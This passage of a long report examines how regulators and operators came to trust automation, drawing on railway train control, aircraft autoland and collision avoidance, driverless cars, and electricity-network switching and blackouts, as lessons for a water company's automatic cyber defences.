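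AI could also make it easier for attackers to practise evading the software or provoking false disconnections. The company therefore cannot assume its detection rate will stay constant as attacks become more common, and it should reduce the software's authority if its attack exercise results get worse.

Some of the most urgent protection does not require automated judgement. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* reports that on 7 April 2026 six US agencies confirmed Iranian exploitation of internet-accessible OT devices, including in the water and energy sectors. Some operators suffered disruption and financial losses. Removing such devices from the open internet would protect them from this kind of access without risking a false alarm.

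People can also isolate vital systems before an attack, when intelligence agencies warn of a growing threat. This avoids the need to recognise an intruder within seconds, but the operator may have to work without its usual connections for a long time. Isolation may also come too late to keep intruders out, since TechInformed reports that operators should assume attackers may already have some access to their OT networks. Automatic disconnection is most useful when an attack comes without warning, because it can protect a station for the minutes or hours until staff can take over.

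## How railways, aviation and road transport accepted automation

Operators have little experience of automatic cyber defence on working services, so the best evidence of how regulators come to trust automation comes from transport. For more than a century, some railways have had equipment that can overrule a driver, and airliners began landing automatically in the 1960s. In each case, the useful questions are how people first tried the automation, what evidence they collected, what persuaded the regulator, and what went wrong later.

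### Automatic trains on the London Underground

London Transport had been considering automatic driving since 1955 and tried it on a short stretch of the District line in the early 1960s, according to an enthusiasts' forum post by jimbo (2019), who had toured the project on a school trip. A larger trial, in normal passenger service, began on the Central line between Woodford and Hainault on 5 April 1964. It used five converted four-car trains (Cravens Heritage Trains, *1960 Tube Stock*). Ten days later, the transport minister objected in Parliament to an MP calling the trains driverless (Hansard, 1964). An operator sat at the front of each one to keep a lookout, work the doors and take over if necessary.

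The trial ran for more than four years before the first part of the Victoria line opened with automatic trains in September 1968. A 1963 BBC report, reprinted by the Macau Daily Times, shows that London Transport already planned automatic trains for both lines, subject to the Ministry of Transport's approval. The trial therefore did not decide whether the new line would be automatic. A bad failure at Woodford might have changed the plan, but the trial mainly served to find faults while they affected only a short branch.

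The design also made approval easier. Victoria line trains picked up two kinds of signal from the rails. One gave driving commands, such as when to start and how fast to go. The other carried safety information continuously, and the train stopped if it lost that signal. An error in the driving commands therefore did not disable the protection. This protection relied on stopping the train, and a pumping station has no equally safe way to stop.

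The conversion moved the door controls into the front cab so that one person could run the train, which threatened the guard's job. In February 1968, seven months before the Victoria line opened, an MP asked the government to ensure that unions were consulted in advance about further automation. The minister replied that the two transport boards would bear this in mind (Hansard, 1968). Keeping an operator on board probably made the change easier for staff and passengers to accept.

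Automation spread slowly after it succeeded on one line. In 1963 London Transport thought introducing automatic trains across the network might take 20 to 30 years. More than sixty years later, eight of the Underground's eleven lines use automatic driving.

### American train control, ordered twice

The Interstate Commerce Commission, then the federal railway regulator in the United States, investigated 80 collisions between January 1911 and March 1922 in which drivers missed or disobeyed signals on lines with automatic signalling. The collisions killed 416 people. On 13 June 1922 the Commission ordered 49 railways to install equipment that would stop a train if its driver failed to act. Each had to equip one section of its network by the start of 1925.

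The Commission could point to two railways that had used automatic stops on a full section, one since 1914 and the other since 1917. It considered the technology well past the experimental stage, but many railways disagreed, and both sides could find support in the trials described in *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), a report in the journal *Railway Signaling*. On a 54-mile Pennsylvania Railroad line, the new equipment had very few "false clear" failures, which are dangerous because the equipment indicates that the track ahead is clear when it is not. But it had 368 other failures in nine months, more than one a day. The railway's signal engineer thought most of these could be fixed. The Commission replied to such evidence that the railways would have fixed more faults by then if they had installed more equipment.

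Experience did change one part of the order. The 1922 rules did not let an alert driver override the automatic brakes. Railways argued that stopping a long freight train automatically could be dangerous, and employees' representatives supported them. The two oldest installations had always allowed drivers to override the brakes, with no known harm to safety. In July 1924 the Commission permitted the override, although some railway officials admitted that it might make drivers careless.

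In the same decision, the Commission suspended a second order covering dozens of additional railways, which had argued that they did not need the equipment or could not afford it. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* had reported that order only six months earlier. New York's transit regulator also revoked a 1923 requirement to submit plans for automatic speed control on one mile of elevated railway, according to *New York Commission Recalls Order*.

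#### Why railways removed the equipment

The federal orders produced working systems, but many did not last. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010) explains that they were expensive to maintain and the regulator and industry abandoned many of them as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. Railway System Controls' *PC Can Remove Train Stop on 1720.7 Road Miles* (1971) reports that one railway, Penn Central, received permission to remove automatic stops from more than 1,700 miles of route. The reasons given for such removals were that the equipment was obsolete and worn out, that railways had made other improvements, and that lines with automatic stops had been no safer than lines without them.

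The comparison of safety records is weaker evidence than it sounds. If railways had put the equipment on their busiest passenger routes, where collisions were more likely, an equal safety record could mean that the equipment worked. But automatic control did not always work. Patterson (1943), reporting for the Commission, attributed a collision in Iowa that injured eleven people partly to a train-control system that did not work as intended. Railways had also let their operating rules lapse there.

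#### The second mandate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began pressing for automatic train control again in 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut killed four people. Railways tested digital systems fairly successfully in the 1980s but did not install them widely, mainly because of the cost. The federal regulator then spent about $40 million supporting prototypes of what became positive train control (PTC), which automatically brakes a train to prevent collisions, derailments from excessive speed, and entry into track work zones. The prototypes generally worked but did little to reduce the estimated cost of a national system.

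In 1994 and again in 2004, the regulator told Congress that the safety benefits did not justify a mandate. Later figures suggest why. Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* cites an NTSB count of 305 deaths in accidents that PTC could have prevented, or about six a year. The regulator estimated that PTC would cost $5.5 billion to install and $820 million a year to maintain, according to the train drivers' union BLET. Maintenance alone would cost more than $130 million for each death prevented. This overstates the cost of saving a life, because the count includes only accidents that the NTSB investigated, and the calculation leaves out thousands of injuries, property damage and any gains in efficiency. Even so, the costs exceeded the benefits by too much for another successful trial to change the result.

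On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB found that the driver had been sending text messages and that the lack of positive train control (PTC) contributed to the accident. On 16 October, less than five weeks after the collision, the president signed a law requiring PTC. The bill dated from May 2007, and both houses of Congress had passed versions of it before Chatsworth. Senators also had in mind a 2005 accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, in which chlorine from a derailed train killed nine people. Chatsworth's main effect was probably to help the bill through its final stage.

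A legal deadline did not ensure that positive train control (PTC) was ready on time. Congress first required PTC by the end of 2015, then moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020, according to an earlier report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Only four of the 42 railways finished by the end of 2018. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) describes continuing trouble with software and suppliers, and the work of making one railway's trains respond to another's equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced two days before the final deadline that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

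### Landing aircraft in fog

Automatic landing reached passengers without a particular disaster forcing its adoption. Britain set up its Blind Landing Experimental Unit at the end of the Second World War, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, a former member's account. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes an early system that followed a radio beam towards the runway, then switched near the ground to a magnetic cable for direction and a radio altimeter for height.

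That system had a single channel (one set of equipment), so a fault could cause errors without warning. With two channels, a computer can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which is right, so the safe response is to disconnect both and return control to the pilot. With three, the system can outvote a faulty channel and keep operating. In the 1960s, The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* presented this majority voting as an answer to airlines' concern about whether they could trust the equipment.

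The number of channels helps explain why airlines first used automatic landing in clear weather. On 3 June 1965, British regulators approved a two-channel system for automatic control of the Trident airliner's flare, when an aircraft raises its nose just before touching down. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965) reports that the system landed 80 passengers at Heathrow a week later, and TravelUpdate's *Which airline made the world’s first autoland in passenger service?* says that the weather was clear. If the channels had disagreed, the pilot could have seen the runway and taken over, but would have had much less chance of doing so in thick fog.

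French engineers also automated landing in stages. In September 1964 their Caravelle airliner received approval to descend automatically to 50 feet, after which the pilot landed it. Accounts of the first full landings differ. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates the first blind landing in scheduled service to November 1966, while *The first autoland in commercial service?* quotes a claim that a Caravelle made the first fully automatic landing with passengers in January 1969. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an automatic landing, since the flare is only one part of a landing.

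Practice landings in clear weather gave unusually useful evidence of how the machine would perform in fog, because equipment such as a radio altimeter works much the same in both conditions. But the pilot is less able to rescue a bad landing in fog. The water company, by contrast, can learn little from ordinary traffic about how its software would handle an attack.

Better-tested functions can still fail in an unexpected combination. In 2009 a faulty radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and the automatic throttle cut power as it would for a landing. The pilots could see that one altimeter was wrong but did not realise that the throttle was using it. They noticed the loss of power too late, and nine people died.

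### Preventing mid-air collisions

A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for a device that would warn pilots directly of collisions. Early designs worked only if every aircraft carried the same new equipment. Howson (1992) notes in *TCAS II*, a report on a British trial, that most attempts failed because of the cost of equipping every aircraft. The early designs would also have raised too many false alarms near busy airports.

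In the 1970s engineers found a cheaper method that used the transponders airliners and many private aircraft already carried to answer air traffic radar. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in 1981. It calculates how much time is left by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, for example, have 25 seconds left. At about that point TCAS II, the version for airliners, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres.

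#### What the airline trials could measure

The FAA's administrator promised to introduce TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in gradual stages. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the trials that followed. In the winter of 1981–82, Piedmont Airlines carried the equipment on scheduled flights but hid its displays from the crews, an early trial in shadow mode. In 1987, pilots on one Piedmont aircraft could see the displays and act on them, but only when the weather was clear enough to see other traffic. United and Northwest then flew near-production equipment on four aircraft under the full range of airline operating conditions.

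These trials totalled about 6,600 flight hours, according to figures from the Federal Aviation Administration. Large airliners had been in only two mid-air collisions in American airspace in 15 years, so the trials were too short to show a reduction in collisions. They measured how often alarms sounded, whether the advice was suitable, and how crews coped. Pilots found the displays useful for spotting traffic, but there were more alerts than expected, and engineers changed the software to reduce them. The main estimate of the safety benefit came from studies based partly on simulation, which suggested that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90% but cause a few new ones.

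#### The mandate after Cerritos

On 31 August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. In December 1987 Congress required TCAS on every airliner with more than 30 seats. At that point the Piedmont trial with visible displays was still running and the United trial had not begun. The FAA had already proposed a similar rule in August 1987, so the accident and the law did more to set the timetable than to introduce the idea.

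Congress also ordered wider use of altitude-reporting transponders. TCAS cannot suggest a manoeuvre unless the other aircraft reports its altitude. GAO's *Air Safety* counted 329 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1975 to 1986, of which 290 involved only private and other non-airline aircraft.

The Office of Technology Assessment considered TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, good enough to install but worried about fitting the whole airline fleet at once, because a fault found late could mean modifying every unit. The office recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet first, or about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, and studying the results. Engineers could simulate alarms and flight paths, but not how pilots and controllers would change their behaviour. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, objected to one compact display for similar reasons.

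Congress later moved the deadline from 1991 to the end of 1993, and the FAA ran a large evaluation as airlines installed the equipment. Earlier studies had predicted that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet up or down to avoid another. The evaluation found that in service, pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted controllers' plans. Engineers revised the software and the training.

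#### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

The trials had also left unclear whether pilots, who are used to obeying air traffic controllers, should still do so when TCAS gives the opposite instruction. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after one crew manoeuvred against its TCAS advice. About 100 people were injured.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, while the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The cockpit timeline from Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, shows a Tupolev pilot pointing out that the system "says climb" and another replying that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft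 descended and collided at 34,890 feet. The collision killed 71 people, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. They might also have missed without TCAS, since the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet and the Boeing would have had no reason to leave its original height. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. A controller in Karlsruhe had also received an automatic warning but could not reach his colleague in Zurich by telephone, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

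The Tupolev crew broke the rule as most Western airlines understood it, but the written guidance was less clear. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the European air traffic agency's view that TCAS advice takes precedence over almost everything else. But the TCAS pilots' guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller came first. The BFU, quoted in the pilots' forum discussion *Investigation Report May 2004*, concluded that there could be only one procedure, which was to follow TCAS. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the international rules changed in November 2003 to require this. In 2008, a software revision made it easier for TCAS to reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite.

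The water company needs an equally clear rule for when its software cuts a connection that the control room wants open. Its staff usually have hours to act, so a named person should be able to overrule the software and should record why. The company should not copy the aircraft rule, which gives TCAS priority because crews have seconds to act and the two aircraft must make opposite moves.

### Driverless cars in California

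Road regulators have had to approve machines that replace the driver rather than help or correct one. California divided the decision into steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

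In August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because stopped driverless cars had obstructed fire crews. A car that stops when its software cannot interpret a situation is fail-safe for its passengers but may be a hazard to everyone else.

Less than two months later, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle struck her and stopped, but its software did not recognise that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging.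 Cruise disputed that account of its meeting with officials. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The staged permits did not prevent the injury, but they let the regulator withdraw a company's permission within weeks and treat companies separately. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, and by January 2025 its cars had driven about 57 million miles without a human driver. The company's researchers estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is much stronger evidence than any pre-launch trial could have provided, although it comes from Waymo and from the cities and roads it chose. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate fewer than one death would be expected over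 57 million miles.

Large-scale use also continued to reveal specific faults. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Their low overall injury rate was not evidence that they followed every important rule.

### What trials, accidents, money and unions contributed

| Case | Trials | Accidents and law | Cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
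| London's automatic trains | Exposed faults on a short branch | Needed ministry approval, with no accident behind it | A new line avoided converting old equipment | An operator stayed on board |
| US train stops, 1920s | Supported the driver override | Collisions led to federal orders | Upkeep contributed to removal | Employees supported the override |
| Positive train control | Showed that prototypes worked | Collisions helped pass a mandate | Delayed adoption for decades | Unions helped draft the rules |
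| Automatic landing | Began in clear weather | No single accident forced approval | Extra channels made equipment more complex | Pilots could take over |
| TCAS | Led to fewer needless alarms | Cerritos led to a legal deadline | Existing transponders made it affordable | Pilots' union questioned one display |
| Driverless cars | Supported each new permit | An injury led to a suspension | Cruise lost its owner's funding | Transport unions sought to keep drivers |

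Trials improved almost all of these systems but seldom decided whether they were adopted. A trial can answer technical objections but can do little about the price, and the American railways had working prototypes for two decades and still judged them too expensive. Congress, by contrast, required TCAS before pilots had finished trying it.

Accidents made people willing to pay more for automation. The 25 deaths at Chatsworth made a slow introduction of PTC harder to defend, although the technology was no cheaper or more reliable than before. But an accident alone was rarely enough to bring about a law. The Connecticut collision of 1969 came 39 years before the PTC law, and the Grand Canyon collision of 1956 came 31 years before the TCAS law. No practical device existed to require in 1956, but by 1986 a design had already flown on airliners, so Congress could set a deadline for it.

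This suggests that pilots give a regulator tested options when an accident suddenly creates pressure to act. If hackers interrupt one company's water supply, ministers may want automatic defences installed quickly everywhere. Another company that has already run a careful pilot will be able to tell them which limits are necessary and how long installation takes. Without that evidence, the deadline is likely to depend more on public alarm than on engineering.

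Workers' attitudes depended a good deal on how automation would affect their jobs. American rail unions joined the group that advised on the PTC rules, and the system protected train crews without replacing them. The unions still disagreed with railways over details, including whether a second crew member should have a display. Driverless vehicles could replace drivers, and in 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a trained person in heavy autonomous vehicles. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

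Labour is not simply an obstacle to automation. In 1924 employees supported a change that made automatic stops more practical, and the pilots' concerns about TCAS displays were about safety. Staff may know about a problem that the trial's designers have missed. The water company's repair crews, for instance, would know which stations are hard to reach in winter.

### Whether the cases show a general pattern

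London's trains and British automatic landing suggest a sequence in which engineers automate a narrow task, keep a person ready to take over, and extend the automation after it has worked for several years. California's permits formalise a similar approach. But people looking for examples of accepted automation tend to find systems that are still in use, whose histories are easy to describe as if each step led naturally to the next.

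The 1920s train stops show what such a selection leaves out. They had trials, a federal mandate, workers' support on an important point and years of operation, yet railways removed many of them. An observer might have called them a success in 1930 and a mistake in 1971, but after the 2008 law they look more like an early attempt at something the country later decided it needed. The result depended on the price of equipment, the railways' finances and when someone judged it, as well as on whether the equipment could stop a train.

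Other projects ended with less notice, including a shared PTC system in Illinois that the federal regulator helped fund. It did not prove viable as planned, although later projects used some of its technology. No register lists every transport trial, including those that companies ended quietly, so nobody can say what proportion led to general use. Accidents are also remembered selectively. Chatsworth and Cerritos are well known partly because laws followed them, while many other collisions led only to a recommendation.

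A better test would take every automation trial that a regulator approved in a given period and follow it for several decades, whatever its outcome. Until somebody does that, the transport cases are more useful as specific warnings than as a model to copy. They give good reason to decide in advance whether staff or software has the final say, to budget for maintenance after the pilot, and to keep collecting evidence once the system is in general use.

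## What small steps in automation do for the resilience of power networks

Electricity companies have automated their local networks in thousands of small steps, sometimes one switch at a time, whereas transport regulators mostly had to judge one large system at a time. The companies' records of how many customers lose power, and for how long, give unusually good figures for the benefit of a small step. But large blackouts show that automatic devices can together disconnect a whole country, even when each does a small, sensible job.

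### How automatic feeder switching works

A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation to perhaps a few thousand homes and businesses. When a tree falls on it, a circuit breaker disconnects the line in a fraction of a second. On an older network, everyone on the feeder then waits while a crew drives along it looking for the damage, even though most of the line is intact.

Automatic switching restores the intact parts while the crew is still on its way. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

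1. Sensors along the line detect the surge of current that a short circuit causes.
2. Software locates the fault. The surge passes every sensor between the substation and the damage but none beyond it, so the fault lies between the last sensor that recorded the surge and the first that did not.
3. The software opens the switches on either side of the damaged section to isolate it.
4. The substation resupplies customers on its side of the damage. For those on the far side, the software closes a normally open switch that connects them to a neighbouring feeder.

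Customers in the damaged section still have to wait for the repair, although it may come sooner because the crew knows where to look.

### What each switch saves

Engineers measure the harm in customer-minutes lost, which is the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes they are without it. Suppose a feeder serves 2,000 customers, a repair takes two hours and automatic switching takes one minute. Switches divide the feeder into *n* equal sections. Customers in the damaged section lose power for 120 minutes and everyone else loses it for one minute, so for *n* above 1:

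*customer-minutes lost* = 2,000 × (120/*n* + 1 × (1 − 1/*n*))

An undivided feeder loses 240,000 customer-minutes. Adding one switch divides it into two sections and reduces the loss to 121,000. A second switch saves about 39,700 more and a third about 19,800, so the first switch provides two-thirds of the gain from dividing the feeder into four.

The same formula works for slower switching. The table uses assumed times of 60 minutes for a crew to reach the switches and operate them by hand, and five minutes for control-room staff to approve a remote operation.

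| Sections | Crew switches by hand | Staff approve remote switching | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 2 | 180,000 | 125,000 | 121,000 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 86,667 | 81,333 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 67,500 | 61,500 |

Most of the improvement comes from remote control rather than from letting software decide. With two sections, remote switching with approval saves 55,000 customer-minutes compared with switching by hand, and removing the approval saves only 4,000 more. Automatic decisions help more in a storm, when a few staff must handle dozens of faults. If approval took 30 minutes because of the queue, removing that step would save 29,000 customer-minutes.

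All these figures are for a neighbouring feeder that can carry the extra load. With two sections, its capacity matters when the fault is in the half nearer the substation, because customers in the other half then depend on it for supply. If it has no spare capacity, all 2,000 customers wait two hours. Averaged over faults in both halves, the loss is then 180,500 customer-minutes, about the same as the loss when switching is done by hand and the neighbour has spare capacity.

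If the software made the connection anyway, the extra load might trip the neighbouring feeder. If that feeder also serves 2,000 customers, an hour's interruption there would add 120,000 customer-minutes of lost supply, slightly more than the switching was meant to save. Pepco Holdings, which supplies Washington, D.C. and nearby states, has its software check how much load the lines were carrying before the fault so that switching does not overload them.

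### Outage indices

Electricity companies summarise a year's interruptions with three standard indices:

- SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total customer-minutes lost divided by the number of customers served.
- SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of customer interruptions divided by the number of customers served.
- CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is SAIDI divided by SAIFI, or the average length of an interruption.

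These figures usually leave out major storms, and American companies generally count only interruptions that last at least five minutes. The five-minute rule makes automatic switching look better than it is. If the two-section feeder has one fault a year and staff take five minutes to approve the switching, all 2,000 interruptions count and SAIFI is 1. With automatic switching, only half of them count and SAIFI falls to 0.5, although the customer-minutes lost fall by only 3%. In many American states a company's income depends partly on these indices, so the company may value saving those five minutes more than its customers do.

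### Results from American networks

In 2009 the US government began a grant programme to modernise electricity networks. The Department of Energy's *Smart Grid Investment Grant Program Final Report* (2017) puts the public investment at $3.4 billion, for projects that ran from 2010 to 2015.

Five of the projects reported on 266 automatic or staff-approved switching operations between April 2013 and March 2014. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that about 270,000 fewer customers had an interruption of more than five minutes, and that there were 38 million fewer customer-minutes of interruption. The department's detailed tables support smaller totals of about 208,000 customers and 18 million customer-minutes. They show a 45% reduction in customers interrupted and a 51% reduction in customer-minutes.

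The baseline was an estimate of what would have happened in the same outages without the new equipment. This removes the effect of weather differences between years, but the result depends on how long the companies assumed manual work would have taken. Several companies had chosen feeders with a poor record or important customers, so the same equipment might help less elsewhere.

Fully automatic schemes reduced the number of customers interrupted by 55%, compared with 35% for schemes that needed staff approval. The gap was much narrower for customer-minutes of interruption, which fell by 53% and 47%. The five-minute rule probably explains much of this, since approval often takes five minutes or more. The comparison is imperfect because different companies with different networks used the two methods.

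#### Chattanooga

EPB, the publicly owned electricity company in Chattanooga, Tennessee, automated its whole network within about 18 months. It installed some 1,200 automatic switches and sensors on 171 circuits, and the complete system was working by spring 2012. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015) compares the indices before and after:

| Year | SAIDI | SAIFI | CAIDI |
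|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 112 minutes | 1.42 interruptions | 78.9 minutes |
| 2015 | 61.8 minutes | 0.69 interruptions | 89.6 minutes |
| Change | −45% | −51% | +14% |

The average interruption became longer because the switches mostly eliminated interruptions that were easy to shorten, and those that remained more often needed a repair. Anyone who judged the project by CAIDI alone would conclude it had made service worse.

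EPB had predicted a 40% reduction in outage minutes. It found that adding more than an average of seven automated switches per feeder brought too little benefit, and it expected those seven to cut the minutes lost to feeder faults by six-sevenths. These figures imply that feeder faults caused about 47% of all lost minutes, with the rest due to equipment such as fuses and transformers. To achieve the measured 45% reduction alone, the switches would have had to prevent nearly all of the feeder-related loss. Other improvements or milder weather may have contributed, though the comparison is rough because the prediction included storms and the measured indices did not.

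Glass, Melin and colleagues (2015), in *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study*, estimated that EPB's automated switches saved customers $26.8 million a year in normal conditions. The equipment cost $48.4 million, or $5.6 million a year over 20 years, excluding the fibre-optic network that EPB already had. Almost all the savings went to businesses, although most of EPB's customers are households. The researchers had no unautomated network for comparison, and Glass worked for EPB.

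Glass and colleagues also examined a severe storm on 5 July 2012. They estimated that 72,622 customers would have had sustained outages without automation, compared with the 32,043 who actually did. This is a 56% reduction, but outage minutes fell by only 29% because the worst damage still needed crews. Their assumption that each automatically restored customer would otherwise have waited 16.8 hours is hard to reconcile with their totals, which imply a saving of only about two hours each.

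EPB's claims show how much the reported benefit of automation depends on the baseline. EPB's *Annual Report 2013* (2013) claims a 60% reduction and 45 million customer-minutes saved in twelve months. That saving is more than twice the minutes customers lost in a normal year before automation, so it must include storms and an estimate of how much worse they would have been. EPB's *Automated Grid*, an undated web page, gives a 55% reduction in outage minutes since the launch, with more than 1,400 switches now in use.

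A better study would compare automated and unautomated feeders in the same weather. PPL Electric made this kind of comparison around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and found that the automated circuits were more reliable, according to T&D World's *PPL Electric Utility Reaps Smart Rewards*. The company would still need to show that the two groups were similar before the automation.

### From staff approval to automatic switching

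NSTAR, then the electricity company for Boston and nearby areas, increased its software's authority in three stages. In the first, control-room staff planned and carried out each switching sequence. In the second, the software proposed a sequence based on a computer simulation, and staff had to approve it before any switching took place. In the third, the software acted alone. NSTAR tested all 166 of its switching schemes in the second stage and made them automatic in 2013.

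Requiring staff to approve the software's proposals served as a test of the software, because faults are common and every storm gave staff new proposals to compare with what they would have done themselves. CenterPoint Energy in Houston still required approval in 2014 and planned to try full automation on a few substations and feeders before extending it. The published results measure customers and minutes saved, but not how often the software chose a wrong sequence, which a regulator would also want to know before deciding whether to remove the approval step.

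The companies found that much of the difficulty lay outside the switching decision. NSTAR discovered that its radio network did not reach some of the switches. Communications have to work when the power network is damaged, so they need to be more resilient than the lines they control. Battery failures were among the most common maintenance problems. Southern Company's network had so many layouts that it needed 20 feeder templates, while suppliers had offered two or three.

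The new devices also needed more frequent software updates than traditional equipment, and therefore more field tests. Georgia Power, one of Southern's companies, built a simulator that could present scenarios to the control software, so the company could train staff and test suppliers' products without a field trial.

### How often protective relays act wrongly

Feeder switching begins after a protective relay has signaled a circuit breaker to disconnect a fault. Relays have done this for over a century, mostly by fixed rules, so their record is a useful check on expectations for newer automation.

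North American companies report every "misoperation", which ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines as a failure to operate, a delay, or an operation when none was required. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 2024 against 19,370 protection operations, a rate of 5.6%.

The misoperation rate has fallen considerably. Daily Energy Insider's *Report finds improved grid resilience to severe weather* gives 9.5% for 2015 and 8.7% for 2016. In the western region, the rate was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years (WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report*, 2025), and 4.3% in the last three months of 2025 (WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*). Bernhagen reports nearly 6% for a Midwestern region in 2024 and expects a similar figure for 2025 (*Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*).

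These misoperation rates need careful interpretation because the denominator depends on the weather. A year of mild weather brings fewer faults and so fewer correct operations, which raises the rate even if the relays perform no worse. In the north-eastern region, the rate rose from 7.4% in 2020 to 12.3% in 2024, partly because there were fewer correct operations. About half of that region's misoperations happen when there is no fault.

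Human mistakes in settings, logic, design or installation caused 39% of misoperations between 2020 and 2024 in ReliabilityFirst's region, which covers parts of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic. Engineers had left test switches open, made wiring errors or loaded settings into the wrong relay. One such mistake in 2024 left a large generator connected during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. Another 17% of misoperations had an unknown or miscellaneous cause, and an undiagnosed problem can easily recur. ReliabilityFirst also warns that staff under pressure to restore power sometimes reconnect equipment before diagnosing the problem, and the relay then misoperates again.

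Misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 significant transmission disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024, or 57%. This share can be far higher than the 5.6% misoperation rate because many relays may operate in a large disturbance. If 15 relays operate and each has an independent 5.6% chance of misoperating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.944¹⁵, or about 58%. The 57% figure therefore cannot show how many of the disturbances a misoperation caused or made worse.

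### The 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the start to Ohio, where alarm software in the control room of the local electricity company, FirstEnergy, had failed without staff noticing. Within about 40 minutes, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees. Relays correctly disconnected each line, and the power it had carried moved to other lines.

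Just after 4:05 p.m., a relay disconnected a fourth major line, from Sammis to Star, although the line had no fault. The relay estimated the distance to a short circuit by dividing the voltage by the current. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so a low result normally means a fault, but a severe overload can also produce one.

Suppose that a relay divides voltage by current, scaled so that the result is 1 at normal load, and trips when the result falls below 0.5. If an overload raises the current to 1.8 times normal and the voltage drops to 85% of normal, the result is 0.85/1.8, or 0.47, and the relay disconnects a line that has no fault. The line's power then moves to neighbouring lines, raising their current and lowering their voltage further. The same thing happened to more lines in Ohio and Michigan, and the network broke apart within minutes.

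The Sammis–Star relay followed its settings. Engineers had set it to reach beyond the end of its own line so that it could back up other relays if they failed, and this made it more likely to respond to an overload as if it were a distant fault. After the blackout, NERC required companies to set such relays to tolerate heavy emergency loads, which gives control-room staff time to reduce the load.

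### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people and was the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), specialists from unaffected countries led the panel, which also included members from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators.

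The failure involved reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply it, so voltage tends to rise on a sunny day when local solar power meets much of the demand.

Shortly after noon, power flows across Europe began to oscillate. Control-room staff in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage in Spain. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32. Their controls kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to output, so the plants also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose again.

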